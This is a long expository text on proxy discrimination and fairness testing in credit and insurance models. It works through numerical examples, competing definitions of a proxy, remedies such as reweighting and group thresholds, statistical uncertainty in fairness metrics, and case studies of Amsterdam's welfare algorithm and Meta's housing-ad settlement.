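A model that is given applicants' postcodes but not their groups will score Southern applicants 0.56 and Northern applicants 0.44. These scores match the average repayment rate in each region, but only because more members of group A live in the South. Moving house would not change an applicant's likelihood of repaying.

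A standard rule of probability shows where the difference comes from. For an applicant with features x, and adding up over the groups g,

P(Y = 1 | X = x) = Σ P(Y = 1 | X = x, G = g) × P(G = g | X = x)

The last term is the probability that someone with these features belongs to group g. For the South, the sum is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. An insurance price that leaves out the characteristic therefore contains an implicit guess at it, as *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) points out. Predicting the outcome as well as possible from the remaining columns produces this guess without anyone programming it.

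If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.5, it approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. This 60-percentage-point gap in approval rates is three times the gap in repayment rates. The lender also refuses 320 people in group B who would have repaid.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses a similar example of a bank and a postcode, and calls the problem "redundant encodings", a term from the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst. The same information is stored in several places, so deleting one copy leaves the others. Some copies are hard to foresee. For example, a 2009 study found that people's Facebook friendships exposed their sexual orientation.

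Deleting the obvious proxies along with the protected characteristic may not help. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that a training algorithm will find less obvious proxies whenever the characteristic helps to predict the target and no permitted variable captures the same information more directly. They call this virtually inevitable and expect it to get worse as firms collect more data. Their argument is convincing for a model with thousands of inputs, but less so for a small credit model with a dozen inputs that a reviewer can examine one at a time.

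### Rival definitions of a proxy

Most people would call postcode a proxy in this example. Income is a harder case, because it reveals something about an applicant's group and also matters in its own right. Suppose the figures are:

| | Higher income | Lower income |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay out of all applicants | 483 of 700 (69%) | 117 of 300 (39%) |
| Group B, would repay out of all applicants | 183 of 300 (61%) | 217 of 700 (31%) |
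| Both groups together | 666 of 1,000 (67%) | 334 of 1,000 (33%) |

Within each group, people with higher incomes are 30 percentage points more likely to repay. Without the group column, the difference is 33 points, so about a tenth of income's apparent predictive value comes from its correlation with group membership.

In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) found that researchers who condemn proxy discrimination disagree about what it is. Four of the main definitions give different answers for postcode and income.

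| A variable is a proxy if | Postcode | Income |
|---|---|---|
| It correlates with the group | Yes (correlation 0.6) | Yes (correlation 0.4) |
| It is associated with the group and influences the decision | Yes, if the lender uses it | Yes, if the lender uses it |
| Its predictive value comes from group membership | Yes, all of it | About a tenth of it |
| It lies on a causal path from the group to the decision | Depends on why people live where they do | Depends on why incomes differ |

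Correlation with a protected characteristic is the easiest definition of a proxy to test, but it includes too many variables. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant, which correlates with race. A doctor who uses the test to predict sickle-cell anaemia is not using it as a stand-in for race. Correlation also depends on which population the analyst studies. A variable could be uncorrelated with race across the state of Georgia but strongly correlated with it in Atlanta.

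*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) separates whether a variable can reveal a protected characteristic from whether a model uses that variable. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) requires both for proxy discrimination. It measures use as influence, the chance that a decision changes when an applicant's value for the variable is replaced with another randomly chosen applicant's. For a lender that decides by postcode alone, the influence is 50%.

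One measure of association runs from 0 to 1 and works in both directions, so a perfect proxy and the group must each reveal the other. Postcode scores 0.16 and income 0.06. A one-way test would flag nearly every model with hundreds of inputs, because all the inputs together will usually reveal almost any characteristic. Tschantz illustrates the two-way rule with a gym that has separate locker rooms for men and women. A locker number reveals a person's sex, but their sex doesn't reveal the number, so the number isn't a proxy. A calculation that converts the number into "men's room" or "women's room" is a proxy, because its result and the person's sex each reveal the other.

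If the tolerances are low enough, this definition flags both postcode and income. Datta and colleagues then leave it to a person to judge whether each use is acceptable. A lender could defend using income as necessary to assess whether someone can afford a loan.

Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, whether a variable is a proxy for a protected characteristic depends on why it is useful for prediction. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which raise the risk of cancer. Membership predicts claims because many members have relatives with the variants. If the model included each applicant's genetic risk, membership would probably no longer help predict claims, so it is a proxy for genetic information. Adding race instead would probably leave membership as predictive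 as before, so it is not a proxy for race, although Black applicants pay more.

This definition separates the two loan variables best. Postcode loses all its predictive value once the model includes the group, while income keeps nine tenths of its own. However, Prince and Schwarcz count a practice as proxy discrimination if its usefulness derives "at least in part" from the characteristic. A literal reading includes income, so the definition needs a threshold.

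The test also assumes that the target variable measures what it is meant to measure. If the lender's Northern branch recorded late payments more strictly than the Southern one, postcode would predict recorded default within each group and pass the test. The hospital algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for health need would have passed for the same reason.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) gives the causal definition, using a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. A variable is a proxy if the protected characteristic affects it and the analyst thinks the variable should not affect the decision. A predictor is free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to a different value would not change the distribution of its predictions. If landlords kept group B out of the South, an arrow runs from group to postcode and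 another from postcode to the decision. If employers paid B less, a similar path runs through income.

Someone still has to decide which paths are acceptable. Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable "resolving" if the characteristic affects it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. Their example is the University of California at Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of women than men because women applied to more competitive departments. After adjustment for department, women's admission rate was slightly higher than men's. This clears the university of discrimination only if choice of department is a resolving variable, which can't be determined from the graph.

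A proxy does not have to be caused by the characteristic it stands in for. Tschantz mentions an employer that wants workers with low healthcare costs and asks applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health leads to both low costs and willingness to gather carts, so the willingness is a proxy for low costs even though neither causes the other.

The choice of definition has legal consequences. Prince and Schwarcz treat the deliberate use of a proxy, as in redlining, as disparate treatment, and accidental use as a kind of disparate impact. United States federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law, so they may help a refused applicant only if the use of the proxy counts as disparate treatment.

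### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues proposed a related causal test in 2017. A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. For an applicant in group B with features x, this means

P(D = 1 if G had been A | X = x, G = B) = P(D = 1 if G had been B | X = x, G = B)

*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) summarises the idea as changing the attribute while holding other factors constant. Factors that the attribute affects still change with it, so only the remaining factors stay constant.

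Suppose discrimination at work costs each member of group B $10,000 a year. An applicant from B earns $35,000, and the lender requires $40,000. The analyst works out what the applicant brings to the job apart from group membership, then changes the group to A and recalculates the income as $45,000. The lender rejects the real applicant but would approve the hypothetical one, so it fails the test. To pass, it could add $10,000 to the income of every applicant from B, but in the United States that would expose it to a claim of disparate treatment.

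The main objection is that nobody can change a person's race or sex and leave everything else the same. If the applicant had been born into group A, she might have had different parents, grown up elsewhere and chosen another career. It is unclear which of these changes belong in the comparison, or whether she would still be the same person. Kilbertus and colleagues note that such interventions are hard to conceive of for individuals and impossible to carry out in a randomised trial. They prefer to intervene on proxies. A researcher can put a different name on an application, which tests how a lender reacts to names but not how a lifetime in group B affects income.

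Both causal approaches also depend on a graph that the data can't fully confirm. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two different causal scenarios, one discriminatory and one not, can produce the same records, so no statistical criterion can always tell them apart. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) notes that the test for proxy discrimination requires a valid graph. Kilbertus's later thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), develops tools that calculate how unfair a supposedly fair model becomes if the graph omits a common cause. A lender that uses causal reasoning should run such a check. The graph may be most useful as a way to make a team write down why it thinks incomes or postcodes differ.

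### How to detect proxies

Every method of detecting proxies requires knowing the group membership of at least a sample of applicants. Teams usually start by training a second model to predict the group from the lender's inputs. Using postcode alone, this model would be right for 80% of applicants, compared with 50% by guessing. If no such model can beat guessing, the inputs probably contain no serious proxy. Otherwise, the team has to find out which inputs make the prediction possible.

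A variable can identify some members of a group even if its overall correlation with group membership is low. Suppose that 40 of the 2,000 applicants live on one housing estate and 38 of them belong to group B. The correlation between living there and belonging to B is only 0.13 because the estate is so small, but a model could still use the address to single out its residents. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test that looks for the value or range of a variable in which the group is most concentrated. In one simulation, a group made up 20% of the population but 91% of the people within a narrow range of a variable. The correlation was 0.02, so a conventional screen would have missed this concentration.

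Sharma sets the threshold by strength of evidence. If a group's share of all applicants is π, and the team wants to flag any value that multiplies the odds of membership by B or more, the threshold is

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

For group B, π is 0.5. If the team chooses a factor of 3, the threshold is 75%, which flags the North (80% from group B) but not lower income (70%). A fixed threshold of 95% for every group would be unfair to small groups, because it requires evidence that multiplies the odds by 19 for a group that is half the population, but by about 614 for a group that is 3% of it. With Sharma's formula and a factor of 19, the threshold for the smaller group is 37%.

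The lender should not run this test on postcodes if it estimated group membership with BISG, because BISG already uses the address and the test would partly compare the address with itself. For other variables, Sharma shows that errors in the estimates make real proxies look weaker, so the lender has to lower the threshold.

The next step is to check whether a suspicious variable predicts repayment within each group. The analyst fits the model with and without group membership as an input and compares the variable's effect. When group membership is included, postcode's effect falls from 12 percentage points to zero, and income's from 33 to 30. New York's financial regulator demands that insurers show their variables do not "serve as a proxy" in ways that may result in unlawful discrimination, and *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends this comparison as a way to do so.

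The comparison is less reliable when two inputs carry almost the same information. Tschantz explains that some training methods then split the weight between them and others choose one almost at random, so a variable's effect can shrink for reasons unrelated to proxies. Refitting the model on several random samples of the data would show how stable the result is.

A team also has to examine combinations of variables. If postcode and income are unrelated within each group, 560 members of B and 60 members of A live in the North and have a lower income. An applicant with both features is 90% likely to belong to B, although neither feature alone gives a probability above 80%. If the team had set the threshold at 83% (a factor of 5), each variable would have passed on its own, but the combination would have failed. Sharma acknowledges that his test doesn't cover combinations.

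A model's inputs can be combined in too many ways to test every combination, so Datta and colleagues test only those the model calculates. Their algorithm breaks a model, such as a decision tree, into its intermediate steps and measures how strongly each step is associated with the protected characteristic and how much it influences the decision. It can catch a bank that refuses people in mainly Black postcodes but hides this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in one. The extra offers make the approval rates look equal, but few of them lead to a loan. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, by Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, presents a version for models that add up weighted inputs. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which a lender that buys its model may not have. Datta and colleagues add that their method can miss a large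 number of weak proxies that matter only together.

Neural networks are harder to analyze because they convert the inputs into long lists of numbers, called representations, that have no obvious meaning. A tester can train a simple model, known as a probe, to predict the group from these numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the decision depends on it. To test for that dependence, the tester can remove the part of the representation that the probe relied on and count how many decisions change.

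Examining single decisions can also help identify proxies. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems* (2025) considers explanations that don't mention a protected characteristic but apply only to people who share it. In its example, a man named Yahya is rated a good credit risk for reasons that sound neutral but hold only for men. A loan officer who read only that explanation would see nothing wrong with it.

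### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to drop the variable. If the lender uses only postcode and makes 1,000 loans in the South, 560 borrowers repay. If it drops postcode and picks 1,000 applicants at random, 500 repay, so avoiding indirect use of the group means 60 fewer repayments. Dropping income would mean 166 fewer, most of them with no gain in fairness by Prince and Schwarcz's definition, because income predicts repayment mostly in its own right.

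*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) points out that a variable can correlate strongly with sex without improving a model's accuracy. Such a variable does no harm through the model's predictions, but there is also no statistical reason to keep it.

A team can instead alter a variable so that it reveals less. Sharma's simplest example is the length of an applicant's credit history, which helps predict repayment but also reveals age. Capping it would hide the difference between a 50-year-old and a 70-year-old while still separating both from a new borrower. His general method trains a model to add a correction, calculated from each person's other features, to their value until no range of the variable has too high a concentration of the protected group.

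Sharma tested the method on California census data, with a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. People recorded as "some other race" make up 12% of the data but 29% of those without a high-school diploma. Removing education lowered the model's accuracy from 0.896 to 0.887, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. A mild correction kept 89% of the accuracy gained from education and reduced the group's 29% share to 24%. A strong correction reduced the share to 14% but kept only 51% of the gain. Sharma works for the lender Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on the method, so an independent test would be welcome.

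Corrected values also make refusals difficult to explain, for example when a lender rejects someone because of an "adjusted" education level that depends on the rest of their file. Several variables together may still reveal which group the person belongs to.

Sometimes the best way to cancel a proxy's influence is to keep the proxy as an input to the model. Suppose high rents in the North reduce applicants' savings by 1,000 dollars, and the model gives one point for every 100 dollars saved. Kilbertus and colleagues' method would add ten points to every Northern applicant's score, so that postcode has no overall effect on it. Deleting postcode from the inputs would leave the rent penalty in place. The correction is only as accurate as the 1,000-dollar estimate, which comes from the causal graph.

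Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a different remedy. The lender trains the model with the protected characteristic included, so that the weights on the other variables reflect only what they predict within groups. In the income example, the trained model adds 30 points for a higher income and 8 for membership of A. When the lender scores an applicant, it enters the population average, half A and half B, instead of the applicant's own group.

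| | Model without the group | Group averaged out |
|---|---|---|
| South | 56% | 50% |
| North | 44% | 50% |
| Higher income | 67% | 65% |
| Lower income | 33% | 35% |

Postcode no longer has an effect, while income keeps the effect it has within each group. In the earlier formula, the lender has replaced P(G = g | X = x), the estimated probability that the applicant belongs to group g, with the group's overall share. Insurance researchers call the result a discrimination-free price.

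Using data from a US programme that directs unemployed workers to job-search help, Pope and Sydnor report that their averaging method predicts better than banning contentious variables outright. IZA World of Labor (2021), discussing similar systems, warns that averaging reduces predictive power. These statements are compatible because averaging discards the information about the group but keeps whatever else the contentious variables reveal.

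The name "discrimination-free" overstates what the method does, though. If the lender approves everyone with a higher income, it still approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B. The scores also stop being calibrated within groups, because all higher-income applicants score 65%, but 69% of those in group A repay and 61% of those in group B. The method removes proxy effects and leaves the lender to justify the rest of the disparity.

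Prince and Schwarcz support the approach but list several drawbacks. The lender must collect data on the protected characteristic and measure how well it predicts default, which could tempt a lender to discriminate on purpose. The calculation is harder for complex models, and regulators may lack the expertise to check it. The approach might also face a legal challenge because the model is trained using each person's group, even though the group isn't used in the lending decision.

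### Insurance after *Test-Achats*

The EU's ban on sex-based insurance prices shows the problem of proxies on a large scale. In its 2011 *Test-Achats* ruling, the European Court of Justice declared insurers' exemption from equal premiums invalid from 21 December 2012. The court held that the exemption defeated the purpose of the 2004 directive on sex discrimination because it had no end date.

Sex predicts car-insurance claims partly because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men. Insurers can't easily observe care, so Prince and Schwarcz expect that if insurers are banned from using sex, their models will shift towards proxies for sex. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) adds that complex models often make this kind of inference from proxies while an insurer is fitting them to data, without anyone asking for it.

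Suppose that young men cost an insurer 1,000 euros a year on average and young women 600, that there are equal numbers of each, and that a person's job has no effect on their driving. If the insurer used neither sex nor any proxy for it, it would charge everyone 800 euros. If 90% of electricians are men and 90% of nurses are women, a model that uses people's jobs but not their sex will charge electricians 960 euros and nurses 640. The 320-euro gap between the two jobs is four fifths of the original 400-euro gap between men and women. Women who work as electricians lose most, because they pay 360 euros more than they would have paid before the ban on using sex.

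The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling, published in December 2011, allow insurers to use factors that correlate with sex if these are true risk factors in their own right. Insurers may use engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but not a driver's height or weight. This rule is close to Prince and Schwarcz's definition. An insurer can check whether engine size qualifies by testing whether it predicts claims among men and among women separately.

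An insurer can also replace the proxy with better information. A device in the car can record speed and sudden braking, which show how carefully someone drives more directly than sex or occupation does. Prince and Schwarcz expect models to rely less on proxies for sex as such data become common. Customers lose privacy, however, because the insurer learns how, and possibly where, they drive. Prince and Schwarcz doubt that eliminating proxies would, in general, justify collecting ever more personal data.

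### What a requirement can say about proxies

Almost every variable correlates with some protected characteristic in some population. Tschantz warns that auditors could go "proxy fishing" and accuse nearly any feature of being a proxy. He concludes that a rule against proxies would forbid almost all classification unless it defined them very narrowly. The requirement "the model must not use proxies" is therefore as untestable as "the model must be fair".

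His objection defeats an absolute ban, but a team can still use the idea to decide what to investigate. It can set a limit on how much of a variable's usefulness may come from the group, and require a reason for any exception. For the loan example, these lines could join the specimen requirement:

| Part | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Screen | The team reviews any value of an input that multiplies the odds of belonging to A or B by 3 or more |
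| Test | No input may lose more than a quarter of its effect on the score when the team adds group membership to the model |
| Combinations | The same limits apply to the intermediate calculations with the most influence on the score |
| Exceptions | The head of credit risk records why the lender needs the input and which alternatives the team tried |

Living in the North multiplies the odds of belonging to B by 4, so the team reviews postcode. Postcode then loses its whole effect and fails, while income loses a tenth and passes. The limits, 3 for the odds and a quarter for the lost effect, are judgments that a team can't look up. Sharma cites interviews in which people who run fair-lending programmes said that regulators had given them no concrete metrics. He suggests first testing variables that everyone already accepts, such as credit scores, and using their results as reference points.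 *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* proposes that lawmakers develop caps on permissible "proxy power" as courts learn more about particular variables.

Prince and Schwarcz also propose that firms give regulators a plausible causal explanation for the variables that matter most. A life insurer that analyses photographs could explain that stained teeth may indicate smoking, but it would have no such explanation for a link between hairstyle and early death. This requirement is a weak safeguard on its own, because people are good at inventing explanations. A lender could claim that Northern applicants default more because the North has fewer jobs. The within-group test would show that this claim is false, since Northern and Southern members of the same group repay equally often.

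## Meeting the requirement and testing it

A team whose model fails its fairness requirement can change the training data, the training method or how it turns scores into decisions. The team then has to show that the change worked, usually with data on fewer applicants than it would like.

### Three places to intervene

If the lender lowers its threshold from 0.7 to 0.5, its model fails the specimen requirement, because the true positive rate rises from 80% in both groups to 96.7% in group A and 86.3% in group B. The lender could fix this in three ways.

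Reweighting changes the data by giving each past applicant a weight, so that some records count more than others in training. If repayment were unrelated to group, 500 people in each group would have repaid and 500 would have defaulted. The 600 people in A who repaid therefore get a weight of 500/600, or 0.83, and the 400 in B who repaid get 500/400, or 1.25. Defaulters get 1.25 in A and 0.83 in B. After retraining, the people who used to score 0.5 score 0.44, because four fifths of them belong to A, whose repayments now count for less. They fall below the threshold, and both groups return to 80%.

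The second method changes the training. Agarwal and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turn the requirement into a penalty. The algorithm looks for the model that minimises

error + λ × (gap − tolerance)

where λ is the price of exceeding the tolerance. It trains a model, raises λ if the gap is too large, lowers it if there is room to spare, and trains again. Each round is an ordinary training run on weighted examples, so the method works with most algorithms. The result is a random mixture of the models from the different rounds. In the loan example, the lender could apply the 0.5 threshold to a random 48% of applicants and the 0.7 threshold to the rest, whatever their group. The rates would be 88% and 83%, exactly at the limit.

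The third method, proposed by Hardt and colleagues, keeps the model unchanged and sets a separate threshold for each group. The lender could approve everyone in B who scores 0.5 but only three in eight people in A with the same score, chosen at random.

| | True positive rate (A, B) | Good borrowers approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5, no repair | 96.7%, 86.3% | 925 | 80% |
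| Reweighted data | 80%, 80% | 800 | 80% |
| Constrained training | 88%, 83% | 860 | 80% |
| Thresholds by group | 86.3%, 86.3% | 863 | 80% |

None of these repairs reduces accuracy. The 250 people who score 0.5 are as likely to default as to repay, so refusing them causes as many mistakes as approving them, though of a different kind. But reweighting refuses 125 good borrowers whom the lower threshold would have approved.

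A more demanding criterion does reduce accuracy, and the size of the loss depends on whether the lender may use the applicant's group. Suppose the lender wants equal selection rates. With a threshold for each group, it could approve 450 people from each and still decide 77% of cases correctly. If it had to treat everyone with the same score alike, its most accurate option would be to approve everyone who scores at least 0.7 and 57% of those who score 0.1, nine in ten of whom would default. Accuracy would fall to 63%. A real model has more inputs, so constrained training would search for a solution that loses less accuracy. It could do so by favouring inputs that reveal the group, which brings proxies back in. In this example, reweighting would leave the selection rates unchanged at 60% and 40%.

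Thresholds by group are therefore often the most efficient repair, but also the riskiest legally. An applicant from A who scores 0.5 and loses the draw can show that the lender would have approved a member of B with the same score. That is disparate treatment in the United States and direct discrimination in the EU. A lender that may not ask applicants their race also can't apply thresholds by race. Reweighting and constrained training use group membership only during development, so they are easier to defend, though a claimant could still object to the purpose of the adjustment.

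### A measured gap is an estimate

Group B's selection rate is 0.67 times group A's, but a different sample of 2,000 applicants would have given a slightly different ratio. The size of this difference depends on how large the groups are.

If each of n applicants has a probability p of approval, the observed approval rate varies between samples with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. A ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so statisticians work with its logarithm, which behaves more symmetrically. A small change in a rate changes its logarithm by that amount divided by p, so the variance of the logarithm is (1 − p)/(np). The two groups are separate samples, so their variances add. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical size of the random error:

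√(0.4/600 + 0.6/400) = 0.047

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.091, in each direction on the log scale. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^0.091, or 1.10, converts the limits back to ratios and gives an interval from 0.61 to 0.73. With 50 applicants in each group, the standard error is 0.208 and the factor is 1.50, so the interval runs from 0.44 to 1.00.

The same reasoning applies to the gap in true positive rates, except that only applicants who would repay count towards the sample size. If 600 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 400 of 1,000 in the other would repay, and both true positive rates are 80%, the standard error of the gap is √(0.16/600 + 0.16/400), or 2.6 percentage points.

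| Applicants per group | 95% interval for a selection ratio of 0.67 | 95% interval for a true positive gap of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.44 to 1.00 | ±22.6 points |
| 200 | 0.54 to 0.82 | ±11.3 points |
| 1,000 | 0.61 to 0.73 | ±5.1 points |
| 5,000 | 0.64 to 0.69 | ±2.3 points |

With 1,000 applicants per group, the whole interval is below 0.80, so the lender can't attribute its failure to meet the four-fifths rule to chance. With 50 per group, the data are consistent both with equal approval rates and with approving B less than half as often as A. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many applicants.

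A requirement therefore has to specify whether a model passes or fails when the data are inconclusive. If a model passes unless the data prove a gap, a lender with few applicants will almost always pass, and has a reason to keep its samples small. If a model fails unless the data prove that the gap is small, as in the specimen, a fair model can fail for lack of evidence.

### The specimen requirement fails its own test

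The specimen requires at least 1,000 applicants per group and an interval that lies entirely within five points. According to the table, with 1,000 applicants per group, even a model with a measured gap of zero has an interval of ±5.1 points, so it would fail. For a model with no true gap to pass nine times out of ten, the lender would need about 3,500 applicants per group. For a model with a true gap of two points, which the requirement allows, the lender would need about 7,800.

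These figures assume that the lender knows whether refused applicants would have repaid. It actually has to estimate this from the random sample it approves below the threshold. If it approves one in ten applicants below the threshold, it will make 40 of these loans in group A, of which about 12 will be repaid, and 60 in group B, of which about 8 will be repaid. The estimate of how many good borrowers it refuses depends on those 20 people, so the interval widens to about ±13 points. The test would need about 23,000 applicants per group for a perfectly fair model to pass nine times out of ten.

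The sample also costs money. The simulated bank earns 300 dollars on a good loan and loses 700 dollars on a bad one. At those rates, it loses 50,000 dollars on these 100 loans, half of what it earns on its 1,000 ordinary loans. The bank can reduce the loss by making the test loans smaller.

So the specimen's evidence line needs correcting. A large lender can pool several quarters and raise the minimum. A smaller one could widen the tolerance to ten points, which cuts the required number to about 6,000 per group. Or it could admit that it can't verify equal opportunity and rely on selection rates and reviews of individual refusals. It shouldn't keep the five-point tolerance and drop the interval without saying so.

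### Small and overlapping groups

A model can treat A and B equally, and men and women nearly equally, while treating women in B much worse than men in B. Kearns and colleagues (2018) named this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. The loan example's 800 approved good borrowers could divide like this:

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 270 of 300 (90%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 480 of 600 (80%) |
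| Group B | 140 of 200 (70%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Both | 410 of 500 (82%) | 390 of 500 (78%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

The measured gap is zero between the groups and four points between the sexes, so neither exceeds the tolerance. Within group B, however, the approval rate among applicants who would repay is 20 points lower for women than for men. The interval for that gap runs from 12 to 28 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

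Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Two groups, two sexes, disability or none, and five age bands make 40 subgroups, with an average of 50 people each among 2,000 applicants. At that size, the selection ratio provides very little information. Forty separate tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will also produce about two false alarms. The team can correct for this by making every interval about 1.65 times as wide, but it will then miss more real problems.

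Kearns and colleagues instead train a second model to find the subgroup that the lender treats most differently. They adjust the first model, search again with the second, and repeat, much as in Agarwal and colleagues' method. To avoid reacting to chance results in tiny subgroups, they multiply each gap by the subgroup's share of the population. As a result, the method can rank the total exclusion of a small subgroup as a lesser problem than a modest gap in a larger one. The 200 women in B who would repay are 10% of all applicants, and their approval rate is ten points below average, which gives 1.0 point. A subgroup of 20 good borrowers who were all refused would be 80 points below average but only 1% of applicants, which gives 0.8 points.

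A subgroup of 20 is too small for statistical tests to be of much use. The lender can instead read all 20 files, or submit matched test applications that differ only in the relevant characteristic.

### After release

Because repayment results take two years to arrive, the lender needs figures besides monthly selection rates. Borrowers who are 30 days late after six months give an early indication of defaults, though only among approved applicants. The lender should also count staff overrides in each direction for each group.

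The team should also count applications from each group, since the rates don't reveal whether people have stopped applying. It should track missing fields and changes in the distribution of scores as well. If a credit bureau changes how it records rent, for example, the change could affect the groups differently even if nobody at the lender changes the model.

Frequent checks cause false alarms. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. The lender could respond to a single alarm by inspecting the data, and start the full failure procedure only after two in a row.

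Slow drift is harder to notice. With 300 applicants per group each month, the gap in selection rates would have to move by about eight points before a single month's figures clearly showed the change. A rise from 20 to 25 points could go unnoticed for months. Pooling a year's applicants would make a shift of little more than two points detectable, so the lender needs a running total as well as the monthly figure.

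### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam followed most of this advice and still stopped its project, Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find real errors in a larger share of them. It gave its code and test results to journalists, whose analysis appears in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. A companion article with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), tells the story through the people involved.

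The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out nationality, sex and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city also admitted that staff had applied the label subjectively.

For its fairness criterion, the city chose the false positive share, the proportion of a whole group that the model wrongly flags. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms people, so no group should bear more of them than another. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the first model:

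| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's criterion) | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three measures show bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth shows the opposite. The city's criterion understates the gap between innocent applicants in the two groups. The figures imply that about 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 53% of Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, it would satisfy the city's criterion, but an innocent non-Dutch applicant would face a 35% chance of investigation and an innocent Dutch applicant a 26% chance.

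The city then reweighted its training data as in the loan example. It gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less among cases worth investigating, and the reverse among the other cases. On test data, this removed almost all of the difference in the false positive share. However, the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the bias against full-time parents, which the city hadn't checked. The City of Amsterdam stated in its public register of algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

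From June to August 2023 the city used the model on real applications, nearly 1,600 in all.

| Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged | Caseworkers | First model | After reweighting, on test data | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch | About equal | Dutch |
| By sex | Women | Men (14% more likely) | No correction attempted | Women (22% more likely) |

The model also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding real errors. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse Reports found no similarly simple explanation for the reversed bias.

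Chance may explain part of the reversal, and neither article gives margins of error. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men, a 22% higher rate for women would be 12.2%, and the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to +5 percentage points. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing. But he acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say that "this is not discriminating", which counts as a failure under a rule like the specimen's.

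Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a system with "enormous bias". The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Some critics had opposed the project from the beginning. The Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients, argued in 2022 that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women worse off without anyone noticing. The pilot's published results don't test this, because they don't break down outcomes by nationality and sex together.

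### Meta's housing advertisements

The US government's case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, produced a numerical requirement. The government alleged that Meta's algorithms used protected characteristics to determine who saw housing advertisements. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. It also agreed to build a system that would make an advertisement's actual audience resemble its eligible audience, meaning recent users who fit the advertiser's criteria.

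The measure, called variance, compares each group's share of the advertisement's impressions (the times it appeared) with the group's share of all advertising impressions in the eligible audience. It adds up the absolute differences and halves the total. If men and women each receive half of all advertising impressions in the eligible audience but men get 40% of this advertisement's impressions, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. Meta would have to move 10% of the advertisement's impressions from women to men to remove the difference. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from surnames and addresses with a version of BISG.

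The two sides agreed on the proportion of advertisements that must stay below 10% and 5% variance. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by the consultancy that reviewed Meta's compliance, gives the results for May to August 2024:

| Variance | Target, 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
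| Sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
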